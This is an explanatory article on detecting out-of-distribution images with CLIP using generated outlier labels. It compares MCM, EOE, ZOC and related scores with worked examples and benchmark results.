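# Generated outlier labels for zero-shot out-of-distribution detection with CLIP

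## Why CLIP needs help to reject unfamiliar images

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but it will eventually be given images that belong to none of them. The listed classes are called in-distribution (ID), and an image from any other class is called out-of-distribution (OOD), or an outlier. OOD detection is the task of identifying outliers instead of assigning them to the nearest listed class. Papers on the subject usually cite self-driving cars and healthcare as areas where a confident wrong label does real damage.

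CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, makes it easy to build an image classifier from class names alone, but it has no built-in way to reject an image that fits none of them.

### Classifying with a list of names

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder, which turns text into a vector of the same length (512 numbers in ViT-B/16, a common version). Radford, Kim and colleagues trained the two encoders together on 400 million captioned images from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The training is contrastive, meaning that each update raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers the similarity between that picture and other captions. OpenAI's plain-language account of the model, *CLIP*, describes the task as finding the text that came with an image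 among 32,768 randomly sampled snippets.

CLIP compares an image with a class name using cosine similarity, which is the dot product of their two vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) reports that CLIP's values mostly fall between 0.1 and 0.3. A score of 0.28 is therefore a good match, and a difference of a few hundredths is large.

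To build a classifier with CLIP, a user puts each class name into a template such as "a photo of a dog", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector. The image encoder turns the picture into a vector, and the program computes its cosine similarity to each sentence's vector. A softmax then converts the similarities into probabilities by dividing each one by a number called the softmax temperature, taking the exponential, and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials so that the results add up to 1. The classifier predicts the name with the largest probability.

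The approach counts as zero-shot because it needs no training images of the ID classes, so it can be applied to a new task by changing only the list of class names.

CLIP's prediction for an image depends heavily on which labels it is offered. OpenAI researchers gave it a set of race labels together with a few offensive terms such as "criminal" and "animal", and it put about 32.3% of the pictures of people aged 0 to 20 into the offensive categories. With the same model and pictures, adding the label "child" cut that to about 8.7%. The first list had lacked a suitable label for many of the pictures.

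### A boat and six wrong answers

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a picture of a boat and six ID classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer and dog. The similarities below are invented but lie in CLIP's usual range.

| Name on the list | Cosine similarity | Probability, temperature 1 | Probability, temperature 0.01 |
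|---|---|---|---|
| airplane | 0.22 | 17.2% | 69.8% |
| automobile | 0.21 | 17.1% | 25.7% |
| bird | 0.19 | 16.7% | 3.5% |
| deer | 0.17 | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| dog | 0.17 | 16.4% | 0.5% |
| cat | 0.16 | 16.2% | 0.2% |

CLIP predicts "airplane" at both temperatures. It has to choose one of the six names in the table because the softmax divides 100% of the probability among them, leaving nothing for "none of these". The mediocre matches don't lower its confidence, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the similarities. Subtracting 0.1 from all six would leave the probabilities unchanged. The problem looks worse at the lower temperature, where a lead of 0.01 over "automobile" becomes 70% confidence in "airplane".

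### Maximum concept matching

The table does contain a hint that something is off. At temperature 1 the six probabilities are nearly equal, as one would expect if no name fits. Ming and colleagues turned this into a test, maximum concept matching (MCM), which has become the standard baseline for zero-shot methods. The score of an image x is its largest softmax probability over the ID names:

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

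Here sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image and the i-th name, τ is the temperature (1 by default), and the sum runs over all K names on the list. If the score reaches a threshold λ, usually set to accept 95% of ID images, the detector classifies the image as ID and assigns it the best-matching name. Otherwise, it rejects the image.

With τ = 1 and similarities this close together, the exponentials are almost linear, so the MCM score is roughly 1/K times (1 + the best similarity − the average similarity). MCM therefore approximately measures how far the best name's similarity exceeds the average for the list. This also keeps the scores close to 1/K. With 100 ID classes, the lowest possible score is 0.01, and Ming and colleagues' threshold is about 0.011.

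Suppose a picture of a dog, compared with the same six names, scores 0.28 for "dog", 0.21 for "cat", 0.20 for "deer", 0.18 for "bird", 0.16 for "automobile" and 0.15 for "airplane". Its MCM score is 0.181, against 0.172 for the boat, so a threshold of 0.175 correctly accepts the dog and rejects the boat.

Ming and colleagues found that a threshold on the best cosine similarity alone, without the softmax, separates ID images from outliers poorly because their best similarities overlap considerably, especially when the list of names is long. They also proved that, above a certain temperature, the softmax score wrongly accepts no more outliers than the raw similarity does. The proof assumes that an outlier's second-highest similarity exceeds the average of all those below the highest by less than some small amount δ. With 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs,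 they put the required temperature at about 0.65, so the default of 1 is high enough.

That only compares two scores, though, and both can be bad. The assumption also doesn't limit how similar the best match can be, which is why lookalikes are a problem. If the image showed a wolf instead of a dog, plausible similarities to the same six names would be 0.27 for "dog", 0.21 for "deer", 0.20 for "cat", 0.17 for "bird" and 0.15 for each of the two vehicles. MCM uses only how clearly one name stands out from the others, and "dog" stands out clearly here. The MCM score is 0.180, practically the same as the real dog's, so the wolf is accepted as a dog.

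Outliers are also harder to reject when the listed classes are closely related. If every name on the list is a bird species, a picture of a listed species matches many of the names fairly well, so its best match barely stands out. This lowers ID scores towards those of outliers, and a threshold that keeps 95% of the ID images must be very low. CLIP's limited ability to distinguish similar classes adds to the problem. OpenAI reports that the model has difficulty telling apart car models, aircraft variants and flower species.

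### Far, near and fine-grained outliers

An outlier is therefore harder to reject the more it resembles something on the list. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) divides the problem into far, near and fine-grained detection. These categories are relative to the list. A wolf is an outlier for any classifier whose list omits wolves, even if CLIP's 400 million captioned training images included plenty of them.

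Far outliers come from unrelated categories. The large-scale test uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as the ID list and takes outliers from SUN or Places, two collections of scene photographs. Researchers use 50 categories from each, chosen to avoid the ImageNet classes, with 10,000 images per subset. They usually also include 110 plant classes from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, and all of Texture, a set of surfaces and patterns. The same four sources serve as far outliers for smaller ID lists of birds, cars, dishes or pets, which differ even more from the outliers.

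Near outliers belong to categories that are not on the list but look similar to ones that are, such as a zebra when the list has "horse". The usual test pairs ImageNet-10 with ImageNet-20, both assembled by Ming and colleagues from ImageNet-1K. The ten classes include horse, Swiss mountain dog, sports car and container ship. Ming and colleagues chose the other twenty for their closeness to the ten in WordNet, a database of word meanings. These include zebra, timber wolf, steam locomotive and sailboat. Closeness in WordNet is only a proxy for visual similarity, and the twenty also include balloon and starfish, which have no obvious lookalikes among the ten. Researchers run the test in both directions, using each set in turn as the ID list.

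Fine-grained outliers belong to the same broad category as the ID classes. Cao and colleagues randomly chose 100 of the 200 bird species in the CUB-200-2011 dataset as ID classes and used the other 100 as outliers, so the detector has to recognize when a bird belongs to none of the ID species. They split datasets of cars, food and pets in the same way. Some researchers treat this setting as a separate field called open-set recognition.

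ImageNet-10 has only ten classes, so results on it may not carry over to a thousand. Two harder tests, SSB-hard and NINCO, use all of ImageNet-1K as the ID list, with outliers close to its classes. SSB-hard came from work by Vaze and colleagues on open-set recognition. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects", from 64 classes and 5,879 images. More than half of the classes are species from an existing collection of nature photographs, and the rest include foods, places and household objects.

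The NINCO team checked every image by eye to make sure it contained no ImageNet object. This affects the scores because, if a supposed outlier actually shows an ID class, the benchmark counts a detector's correct acceptance as an error. When Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned samples of 400 images from eleven older test sets, 2,715 images were left. Both NINCO and ImageNet-20 remain in use as tests, for example in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

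### Counting the errors

Two measures recur throughout this literature, and a ten-image example shows how they work. Suppose a detector gives five ID images the scores 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.40, and five outliers the scores 0.65, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. A higher score means the image is more likely to be ID.

FPR95 is the share of outliers that the detector wrongly accepts when the threshold lets through 95% of ID images, so lower is better. With only five ID images, the threshold has to let through all of them, because four out of five would be 80%. This puts the threshold at 0.40. Two of the five outliers, at 0.65 and 0.50, also get through, so FPR95 is 40%.

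AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random outlier, so random scoring would average 50%. Five ID images and five outliers make 25 pairs. The ID images at 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 score higher than all five outliers, the one at 0.60 scores higher than four, and the one at 0.40 scores higher than three. The ID image therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 88%.

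FPR95 and AUROC can respond quite differently to the same change in scores. If the score of the weakest ID image drops from 0.40 to 0.05, the threshold must drop with it. The detector then accepts all five outliers, and FPR95 jumps from 40% to 100%, while AUROC falls only to 76%. FPR95 is very sensitive to the few ID images with the lowest scores, whereas AUROC averages over all ID images. FPR95 also requires a sample of ID images to set the threshold. Benchmarks include one, but someone who starts with only class names doesn't have one.

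### Adding names that are not on the list

MCM's failures could mean that CLIP cannot distinguish a wolf from a dog, or only that the list lacked a label for one of them. Cao and colleagues tested this by adding the real class names of the test outliers to the list. Detection improved a great deal, so the list accounts for a good part of the failures. For sibling species of bird, however, many outliers go undetected even with their real names on the list.

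A simple remedy is to add "boat" to the six names in the earlier example. If "boat" scores 0.27 against the picture, higher than the 0.22 for "airplane", the detector can reject the picture on that basis. A name added for this purpose is an outlier label, and the ID score has to account for the softmax probability it receives.

In real use, though, nobody has the true outlier names. Esmaeilpour and colleagues make this objection to earlier work by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, who assumed that a set of such names was available. Generated outlier labels are a machine's guesses at those names. Esmaeilpour and colleagues get theirs from a captioner, a model that describes a picture in words, which they trained on top of CLIP's image encoder. It proposes new labels for every test image. Cao and colleagues instead ask a large language model, giving it only the ID class names before any test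 image arrives. If the list includes "horse", they ask for categories that look like a horse.

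## How outlier labels compete with known classes

### Giving CLIP the right names

Outlier labels should help most when someone supplies the correct ones. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) tried this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 32-by-32-pixel images with 10 and 100 classes. The collections share no class names, but some classes are similar, such as "automobile" and "truck" in CIFAR-10 and "bus" and "pickup truck" in CIFAR-100.

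One experiment used one image collection as the in-distribution (ID) set and another as the outliers, without any training on either collection. CLIP was given the class names of both, and a single softmax was applied to the combined list. The ID score was the sum of the probabilities of the ID names. For far outliers, the experiment used SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, with "number" as the only outlier label.

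| ID classes | Outliers | Outlier labels | AUROC without them | AUROC with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | the 10 CIFAR-10 names | 69.49% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | the 100 CIFAR-100 names | 89.17% | 94.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | "number" | 93.05% | 99.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | "number" | 96.90% | 99.95% |

(With only ID names on the list the sum would be 1 for every image, so the figures without outlier labels must come from a different score, presumably the largest probability.)

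With CIFAR-100 as the ID set, ten extra names raise AUROC by 25 points to 94.68%. This is close to human performance on these blurry images, since Fort and colleagues sorted 3,780 of them by hand and reached 95.9%. The two CIFAR rows end at the same AUROC because swapping the ID and OOD sets turns every score p into 1 − p and also swaps which images should score higher.

These results depend on knowing in advance what the outliers will be. Every outlier in the CIFAR tests belongs to a class on the list, and "number" works for SVHN because the experimenters knew that all the outliers were digits. Fort and colleagues have in mind applications where developers have no outlier images but know the names or descriptions of the outlier classes. Most developers don't know these, because the images that cause trouble are often ones nobody planned for.

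Fort and colleagues also tried making outlier labels by putting "the opposite of" in front of each ID name. This did worse than using no outlier labels, with an AUROC of 61.37% when CIFAR-100 was the ID set and 71.89% when CIFAR-10 was. Outlier labels only help if they match outliers better than they match ID images, and these probably didn't because CLIP's vector for "the opposite of dog" lies close to its vector for "dog". A picture of a dog would then match both labels and lose much of its ID probability.

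### Turning the competition into a score

Once the list contains both kinds of label, there are several ways to turn the similarities into one number. Suppose the list has K ID labels followed by L outlier labels. As in MCM, the softmax probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

but the sum now runs over all K + L labels. In each score below, a higher value means that the image is more likely to be ID.

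The **summed score** is the one Fort and colleagues used:

S = Σ pᵢ over the ID labels

Esmaeilpour and colleagues use the same quantity in ZOC, their captioner-based method, but report it as 1 − S, the total probability of the outlier labels. This only reverses the ranking of the images.

The **denominator-only score** keeps MCM's idea of taking the best ID label:

S = max pᵢ over the ID labels

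The only difference from MCM is that the outlier labels now appear in the denominator of the softmax and take a share of the probability. Cao and colleagues considered this the obvious first attempt, but found that it barely moved the scores. Their own method, EOE ("Envisioning Outlier Exposure"), therefore adds an outlier penalty:

S = max pᵢ over the ID labels − β × max pₖ over the outlier labels

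The outlier labels now count twice, once in the denominator and once in the subtracted term. The weight β is 0.25 in the main results.

Cao and colleagues also tested simpler alternatives. The **difference of maxima** skips the softmax altogether, so it has no temperature:

S = max sᵢ over the ID labels − max sₖ over the outlier labels

The **hard rule** rejects an image when the label most similar to it is an outlier label. If the most similar label is an ID label, the image gets its ordinary MCM score, computed from the ID labels alone. Cao and colleagues implement rejection by assigning a score of 1/K, the lowest value MCM can take.

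### A zebra and a horse

Suppose the ID labels are "horse", "dog" and "cat", and the outlier labels are "giraffe" and "zebra". These similarities are invented but realistic:

| Label | Zebra photo | Horse photo |
|---|---|---|
| horse (ID) | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| dog (ID) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| cat (ID) | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| giraffe (outlier) | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| zebra (outlier) | 0.31 | 0.27 |

They give the following scores:

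| Score | Horse, τ = 1 | Zebra, τ = 1 | Horse, τ = 0.01 | Zebra, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (ID labels only) | 0.352 | 0.346 | 0.9995 | 0.991 |
| Summed | 0.596 | 0.588 | 0.947 | 0.018 |
| Denominator only | 0.210 | 0.203 | 0.946 | 0.018 |
| With penalty, β = 0.25 | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.934 | −0.226 |
| Difference of maxima | 0.03 | −0.04 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Hard rule | 0.352 | 0.333 | 0.9995 | 0.333 |

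At the low temperature, MCM gives the zebra photo a score of 0.991 because "horse" fits clearly better than "dog" or "cat", the only other labels. Adding the outlier label "zebra" reduces the probability of "horse" to less than 2%.

At temperature 1, the outlier labels hardly seem to matter. The denominator-only scores of the two photos differ by about 0.007, roughly the same as under MCM. The penalty lowers the horse's score by 0.051 and the zebra's by 0.053, which widens the gap to about 0.009.

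A wider gap helps only if it grows relative to the ordinary variation among ID images, which one pair of photos can't show. Doubling every score, for example, would widen the gap but change no decision.

The example also supports a warning from Ming and colleagues that these softmax values are not necessarily the probability that an image is an outlier. For the same zebra photo, the two outlier labels together receive 41% at temperature 1 and 98% at temperature 0.01. The values are useful only for ranking images and setting a threshold.

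### What the temperature changes

The temperature also affects what each score actually measures. At τ = 1 the exponentials are almost linear, as they were for MCM. Writing N for the total number of labels, K + L, the denominator-only score is roughly

(1 + best ID similarity − average similarity) / N

where the average runs over all the labels. With the penalty, the score becomes roughly

(1 − β + best ID similarity − β × best outlier similarity − (1 − β) × average similarity) / N

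β determines what the best ID label is compared with. At β = 0 it is compared with the average label, while at β = 1 the average cancels out and the score is the difference of maxima divided by N. Intermediate values mix the two.

The summed score looks much less sensible at this temperature. It ranks images by their average similarity to the ID labels minus their average similarity to the outlier labels. With a thousand ID labels, the correct one hardly affects the average.

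At τ = 0.01, by contrast, a label whose similarity is 0.05 below the highest gets less than 1% of the top label's weight. Usually only the best ID label and the best outlier label matter, so the summed and denominator-only scores of the horse photo are nearly equal (0.947 and 0.946). Both scores then order images much as the difference of maxima does. They differ more when several ID labels are nearly tied for the highest similarity, as happens with bird species. The summed score adds those labels' probabilities, while the denominator-only score counts just one of them and is therefore lower for an image that resembles several known species.

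The published methods don't all use the same temperature. MCM's default is 1. EOE's formula has no temperature term, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1, and its results are consistent with that. For example, under this formula β = 1 should perform like the difference of maxima, and with ImageNet-1K as the ID set and Texture as the outliers, their FPR95 values are 75.04% and 75.65%.

Fort and colleagues apply the softmax directly to the dot products and give no temperature. A literal reading implies a temperature of 1 if the vectors have unit length, but they don't specify whether the vectors do.

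ZOC must have used a temperature far below 1, although Esmaeilpour and colleagues don't state it either and their formula also seems to imply 1. In a test with 20 ID classes, they highlight generated labels that receive more than 10% of the probability. At temperature 1, a label competing with at least 20 others can only get that much if its similarity is about 0.8 higher than is typical for the rest, and CLIP's similarities don't spread nearly that far. Anyone who reimplements ZOC from the formula alone would therefore get a different detector.

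Raising the temperature above 1 makes little difference. When Ming and colleagues tested MCM with 100 ImageNet classes as the ID set and iNaturalist as the outliers, a softmax at τ = 1 cut FPR95 by 22.6 points compared with using the highest raw similarity, and τ = 10 gave similar results. The linear approximation predicts this because a higher temperature shrinks all the differences by the same factor, which leaves the order of the images almost unchanged.

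### How much weight to give the penalty

Cao and colleagues varied β from 0 to 1 on most of their benchmarks. The table gives FPR95 in percent. The first three columns of results use ImageNet-1K as the ID set and 500 outlier labels, and the average covers iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Texture. The next two use ImageNet-10 as the ID set and ImageNet-20 as the OOD set. The last is the average of the four fine-grained tests (birds, cars, food and pets), also with 500 outlier labels.

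| Score | ImageNet-1K, average | iNaturalist only | Texture only | ImageNet-10, 1 label per class | ImageNet-10, 10 labels per class | Fine-grained average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.77 | 30.92 | 57.85 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 68.72 |
| β = 0 | 37.54 | 24.34 | 55.87 | 6.43 | 6.10 | 65.39 |
| β = 0.25 | 30.09 | 12.29 | 57.53 | 7.40 | 3.63 | 60.52 |
| β = 0.5 | 28.52 | 8.20 | 62.23 | 12.73 | 1.97 | 56.51 |
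| β = 0.75 | 29.55 | 7.14 | 68.18 | 24.40 | 4.30 | 54.52 |
| β = 1 | 32.12 | 7.47 | 75.04 | 60.63 | 18.37 | 55.55 |

On ImageNet-1K, putting the labels in the denominator (β = 0) lowers the average from MCM's 42.77% to 37.54%. With the same labels, subtracting the penalty at β = 0.25 lowers it further to 30.09%, so more than half of EOE's improvement over MCM on this test comes from the penalty.

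The outlier sets respond differently to the penalty, which the average doesn't show. Increasing the penalty weight β improves detection on iNaturalist up to β = 0.75, but steadily worsens it on Texture from β = 0 onwards. The generated labels are mostly names of things, so they probably don't match images of surfaces and patterns very well. If so, the penalty would lower the scores of ID images about as much as those of Texture outliers, or more.

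A heavy penalty can make detection much worse, as it does on ImageNet-10. With one outlier label per class, β = 1 raises FPR95 to 60.63%, compared with 5.00% for MCM, which uses no outlier labels. AUROC falls much less, from 98.71% to 89.24%. This pattern suggests that a minority of ID images now score very low and pull the threshold down, as the single low-scoring ID image did in the earlier ten-image example.

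A single bad outlier label could be enough to raise FPR95 sharply. If the ten ID classes have equally many images, each class accounts for 10% of them, so an outlier label that matches one class's images too well could push more than 5% of all ID images to the bottom of the score ranking. The published figure is also an average over three separately generated sets of labels, so one particularly bad set might account for much of it.

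Even β = 0.25, at 7.40%, is slightly worse than MCM in this column. With ten labels per class, β = 0.25 is better than MCM, and β = 0.5 is better still, at 1.97%. Perhaps a larger set of labels makes the penalty more even across the ID classes, whereas with one label per class the result depends heavily on each name.

Cao and colleagues recommend setting β between 0.25 and 0.5. This looks like a reasonable compromise, though the best value is 0.75 on the fine-grained tests and 0 on Texture. Someone who has only class names has no outliers for tuning β. The ablation used the same test sets as the main results, so it doesn't show how well the recommended range works on new data. However, the main results on ImageNet-1K and the fine-grained tests use 0.25, which isn't the best value for either, so they don't come from choosing the best-scoring β.

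When the quality of the outlier labels is unknown, setting β too low is safer than setting it too high. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0 worsens results by about 7 points on ImageNet-1K and 5 points on the fine-grained average, while raising it from 0.25 to 1 can worsen them by more than 50 points on ImageNet-10.

### Comparing the scores

Cao and colleagues also compared their score with the alternatives on three hard tests. Two use ImageNet-1K as the ID set, one with Texture as the outliers and the other with NINCO. The third splits a food dataset into 50 ID classes and 51 outlier classes. The MCM row comes from their results on the same tests.

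| Score | Texture, FPR95 | NINCO, FPR95 | Food, FPR95 | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM (no outlier labels) | 57.85 | 79.40 | 43.38 | 60.21 | 84.04 |
| Hard rule | 60.58 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 86.86 | 81.35 |
| Energy difference | 78.82 | 78.98 | 45.89 | 67.90 | 80.78 |
| Difference of maxima | 75.65 | 74.21 | 44.90 | 64.92 | 80.53 |
| Denominator only | 55.88 | 78.05 | 41.04 | 58.32 | 84.35 |
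| With penalty, β = 0.25 | 57.55 | 73.63 | 37.95 | 56.37 | 84.85 |

The hard rule's two values of 100% follow from its definition. Every image that matches an outlier label more closely than it matches any known class gets the lowest possible score, 1/K. If more than 5% of the ID images get this score, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images must be 1/K, so it also accepts every outlier.

On NINCO and Food, more than 5% of the in-distribution (ID) images must have matched an outlier label best. The hard rule still separates many of the images on Food, where its AUROC is 85.39%, but it can't be adjusted to keep 95% of the ID images. It might be acceptable to a user who can tolerate losing more of them.

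The energy difference is the logarithm of the summed exponentials for the ID labels minus the same quantity for the outlier labels. (The paper's formula has a minus sign in front, which would give outliers the higher scores, so it presumably follows the opposite convention.) If the inputs are cosine similarities, the difference equals the logarithm of the summed ID probability divided by the summed outlier probability, so it ranks images exactly as the summed score does at the same temperature.

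That would make this row a test of the summed score with EOE's labels. The average FPR95 is 67.90%, which is worse than with no outlier labels. This is expected at temperature 1, because the score then compares averages. We can infer little about ZOC from this result, because ZOC must have used a much smaller temperature and generates its labels from the image.

The difference of maxima also does worse than MCM on average, although it does clearly better on NINCO. Fort and colleagues' experiment shows that comparing ID and outlier labels directly can work very well when the outlier labels are the true class names. When the names are guessed, an ID image may closely match one of them, and the difference of maxima then gives that guess as much weight as the ID label.

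The penalty with β = 0.25 has the best average, but it leads the denominator-only score by only about 2 points of FPR95 and half a point of AUROC, and it does worse than that score on Texture. These are the only two scores in the table that have a lower FPR95 than MCM on all three tests, and the penalty's margin over MCM on Texture is just 0.3 points.

### How the number of labels shifts the score

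Every extra label takes a share of the softmax probability, whether or not it resembles the image. At temperature 1 that share is substantial. Adding ten more outlier labels to the list for the zebra and horse photos, all irrelevant and with a similarity of 0.15 to both, would lower the horse photo's summed score from 0.596 to 0.212 and the zebra photo's from 0.588 to 0.210. At temperature 0.01 neither score would change noticeably.

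A drop like this does little harm if every image is scored against the same labels. EOE fixes its labels before testing, so all scores fall together and the threshold can be lowered to match. The threshold has to be reset whenever the list of labels changes. With ImageNet-1K as the ID set, MCM scores cannot fall below 1/1,000. Adding 500 outlier labels lowers denominator-only scores to around 1/1,500, so a detector that kept its MCM threshold would reject almost every image.

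Labels that differ from image to image are a bigger problem. If only the horse photo had the ten irrelevant labels, it would score 0.212 against 0.588 for the zebra photo, and the detector would accept the zebra before the horse. ZOC builds a new set of labels for each image from the most likely words at each position in a caption, so the size of the set can vary with how often those words repeat. A small temperature removes most of the effect, which is another reason to think Esmaeilpour and colleagues used one.

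They do discuss one kind of irrelevant label, function words such as "the" that appear in every caption. They argue that these can stay on the list because a word present for every image doesn't affect the ranking, and so leaves AUROC unchanged. But such a word can change the ranking. Suppose the exponentials of the ID labels add up to 2 for one image and those of its outlier labels to 1, giving a summed score of 0.67. For a second image, the sums are 1 and 0.4, giving 0.71. If a common word adds 1 to both denominators, the scores become 0.50 and 0.42, and the order reverses. In practice, the effect is probably small as long as such words match the images much worse than the leading labels do.

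More labels also mean more chances for one of them to match an image well. This raises the best outlier similarity for outliers, as intended, but also for ID images. Which effect is larger depends on the dataset. Cao and colleagues' results at β = 0.25 go in both directions:

| ID set | Outliers | MCM | Fewest labels | Middle | Most labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K (100, 300 or 500 labels) | four far sets | 42.77 | 33.36 | 32.94 | 30.09 |
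| ImageNet-10 (1, 3 or 10 per class) | ImageNet-20 | 5.00 | 7.40 | 4.20 | 3.63 |
| ImageNet-20 (1, 3 or 10 per class) | ImageNet-10 | 17.40 | 9.40 | 13.93 | 16.20 |

As the list of outlier labels grows, FPR95 falls with ImageNet-10 as the ID set but rises with ImageNet-20. On ImageNet-20, going from one label per class to ten removes most of the gain that one label per class had achieved. On ImageNet-1K, the first 100 labels account for about three quarters of the total improvement, and the next 400 for the rest.

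## Captioners that propose labels for each image

ZOC, the captioner-based method of Esmaeilpour and colleagues, takes its candidate labels from the test image itself, so nobody has to guess in advance what the outliers will be. However, the captioner also produces fitting words for ID images, and those words compete with the correct ID label.

### From an image to a set of labels

CLIP can compare text with an image but can't write text, so Esmaeilpour and colleagues attached a text decoder, a model that writes a sentence one word at a time. They started from BERT-large, a language model with 24 layers, and connected every layer to the output of CLIP's image encoder.

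They trained the decoder on captions from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of captioned photographs, and left both CLIP encoders unchanged. At each position in a caption, the decoder learned to predict the next word from the image and the correct preceding words. This method, called teacher forcing, has the known weakness that in use the decoder must continue from its own earlier words, including any mistakes. They accepted this because ZOC needs relevant words but doesn't need them to form a good sentence.

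For each test image, ZOC then works as follows:

1. The decoder writes a description, word by word, up to a maximum length.
2. At each position, ZOC keeps the 35 most probable words, including the 34 or so that don't appear in the description.
3. All these words together, without repeats, are the outlier labels for this image.
4. ZOC puts every ID name and every generated word into the sentence "This is a photo of a ..." and adds up the softmax probability of the generated words.

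A ten-word description would yield at most 350 labels, and fewer after removing repeats. Each label is a single word from the decoder's vocabulary, so a name like "steam locomotive" can't be a label.

The decoder never proposed "boat" for the picture of a boat from the first section, but ZOC correctly rejected the image because the words the decoder did propose fit it better than "airplane" or any of the other five ID names. For example, suppose that "sail", "harbour" and "water" have similarities of 0.26, 0.25 and 0.23, all other generated words match much worse, and "airplane" has 0.22. At a temperature of 0.01, the six ID names together would then receive about 2% of the probability.

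### Why ZOC keeps so many words

Captioning systems normally search for the single best description of an image. Esmaeilpour and colleagues argue that this description isn't diverse enough for outlier detection. A caption has room for only a few nouns, and if none of them fits the main object well, an outlier can match only the ID names. Keeping 35 words per position provides many more labels that might fit the outlier.

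The words are less diverse than you might expect from their number. The decoder predicts each word from the words before it, so the alternatives at one position all continue the same sentence. If the description begins "a man holding a", the 35 candidates for the next word will mostly be things that people hold. A mistake early in the sentence could affect many of the labels.

Diversity also has a drawback for ID images. If "dog" is an ID class, the 35 most probable words for a picture of a dog could easily include "puppy", which fits about as well as the correct name.

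The team chose 35 words per position using MS-COCO's validation images, where they found that the meaningful words were among the top 35. This avoids tuning the method on test outliers, which they criticize as common practice in the field. However, they didn't test how detection changes with fewer or more words. They write that an ablation study was impossible because ZOC needs all of its parts to function. ZOC does need its decoder, but they could have compared 35 words per position with one, or with 35 random words. Without such a comparison, they have argued for the benefit of diversity but haven't tested it.

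### Results with up to 20 known classes

Esmaeilpour and colleagues tested ZOC on five tasks built from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes:

- CIFAR-10 has 6 ID classes and 4 outlier classes.
- CIFAR-100 has 20 ID classes and 80 outlier classes.
- CIFAR+10 has the 4 non-animal classes of CIFAR-10 as ID classes and 10 animals from CIFAR-100 as outliers.
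- CIFAR+50 has the same 4 ID classes and 50 animals as outliers.
- TinyImageNet has 20 ID classes and 180 outlier classes.

The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over five ways of splitting the classes. (CIFAR+50 allows only one split, which explains its reported standard deviation of zero.)

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
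| CLIP, largest softmax probability | 88.0 | 78.1 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 80.4 | 87.3 |
| CLIP fine-tuned with CAC | 89.3 | 83.5 | 96.5 | 95.8 | 84.6 | 89.9 |
| ZOC | 93.0 | 82.1 | 97.8 | 97.6 | 84.6 | 91.0 |

ZOC beats CLIP's plain softmax on all five tasks, by 2.6 to 5.0 points. Both methods use the same CLIP encoders and no training images of the ID classes, so the gain must come from the generated labels and the score that uses them.

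Class anchor clustering (CAC) is a stronger competitor. It trains a classifier to gather the images of each ID class tightly around a fixed point and rejects images that land far from all of these points. Starting from CLIP, it beats ZOC on CIFAR-100 and ties with it on TinyImageNet. Both tasks have 20 ID classes, while the tasks that ZOC wins have four or six. This is weak evidence that more ID classes favour CAC, because the difference on CIFAR-100 is 1.4 points and ZOC's results have a standard deviation of 2.1 points across the splits. The two results still contradict the paper's claim that ZOC outperforms all baselines "by a large margin". But CAC needs labelled training images of every ID class and ZOC needs none, so coming close to CAC is a good result for ZOC.

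On TinyImageNet, ZOC gave many tractors low outlier scores because they matched the ID names "school bus" and "go-kart" more closely than the generated words. Some koalas likewise matched "orangutan" or "German shepherd". ZOC did much better on skirts. It can also wrongly reject ID images, as when the word "coffee" helps to reject a picture of the ID class "espresso".

### A better captioner and a filter

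Ming and colleagues doubted that a decoder trained on MS-COCO could handle ImageNet, since many ImageNet categories don't appear in its captions. For a fairer comparison with MCM, they built an improved version with three components:

- **A captioner.** ClipCap uses GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to write a caption from the output of CLIP's image encoder. Its training set, Conceptual Captions, is much larger than MS-COCO.
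- **A parser.** The software library spaCy picks out the nouns in the caption, and these become the outlier labels.
- **A filter.** It removes any noun that is identical to an ID name.

They explain the filter with a picture of a bird in a tree, where "bird" is an ID class. The caption yields "bird" and "tree". Without the filter, the list contains "bird" twice, once as an ID label and once as an outlier label, and both copies have the same similarity to the image. Each gets about half the probability, so the ID score is only about 0.5 even though the classifier recognizes the image. The filter removes the outlier copy, which raises the score to nearly 1. For an outlier with the caption "man in the desert", the score is close to 0 with or without the filter.

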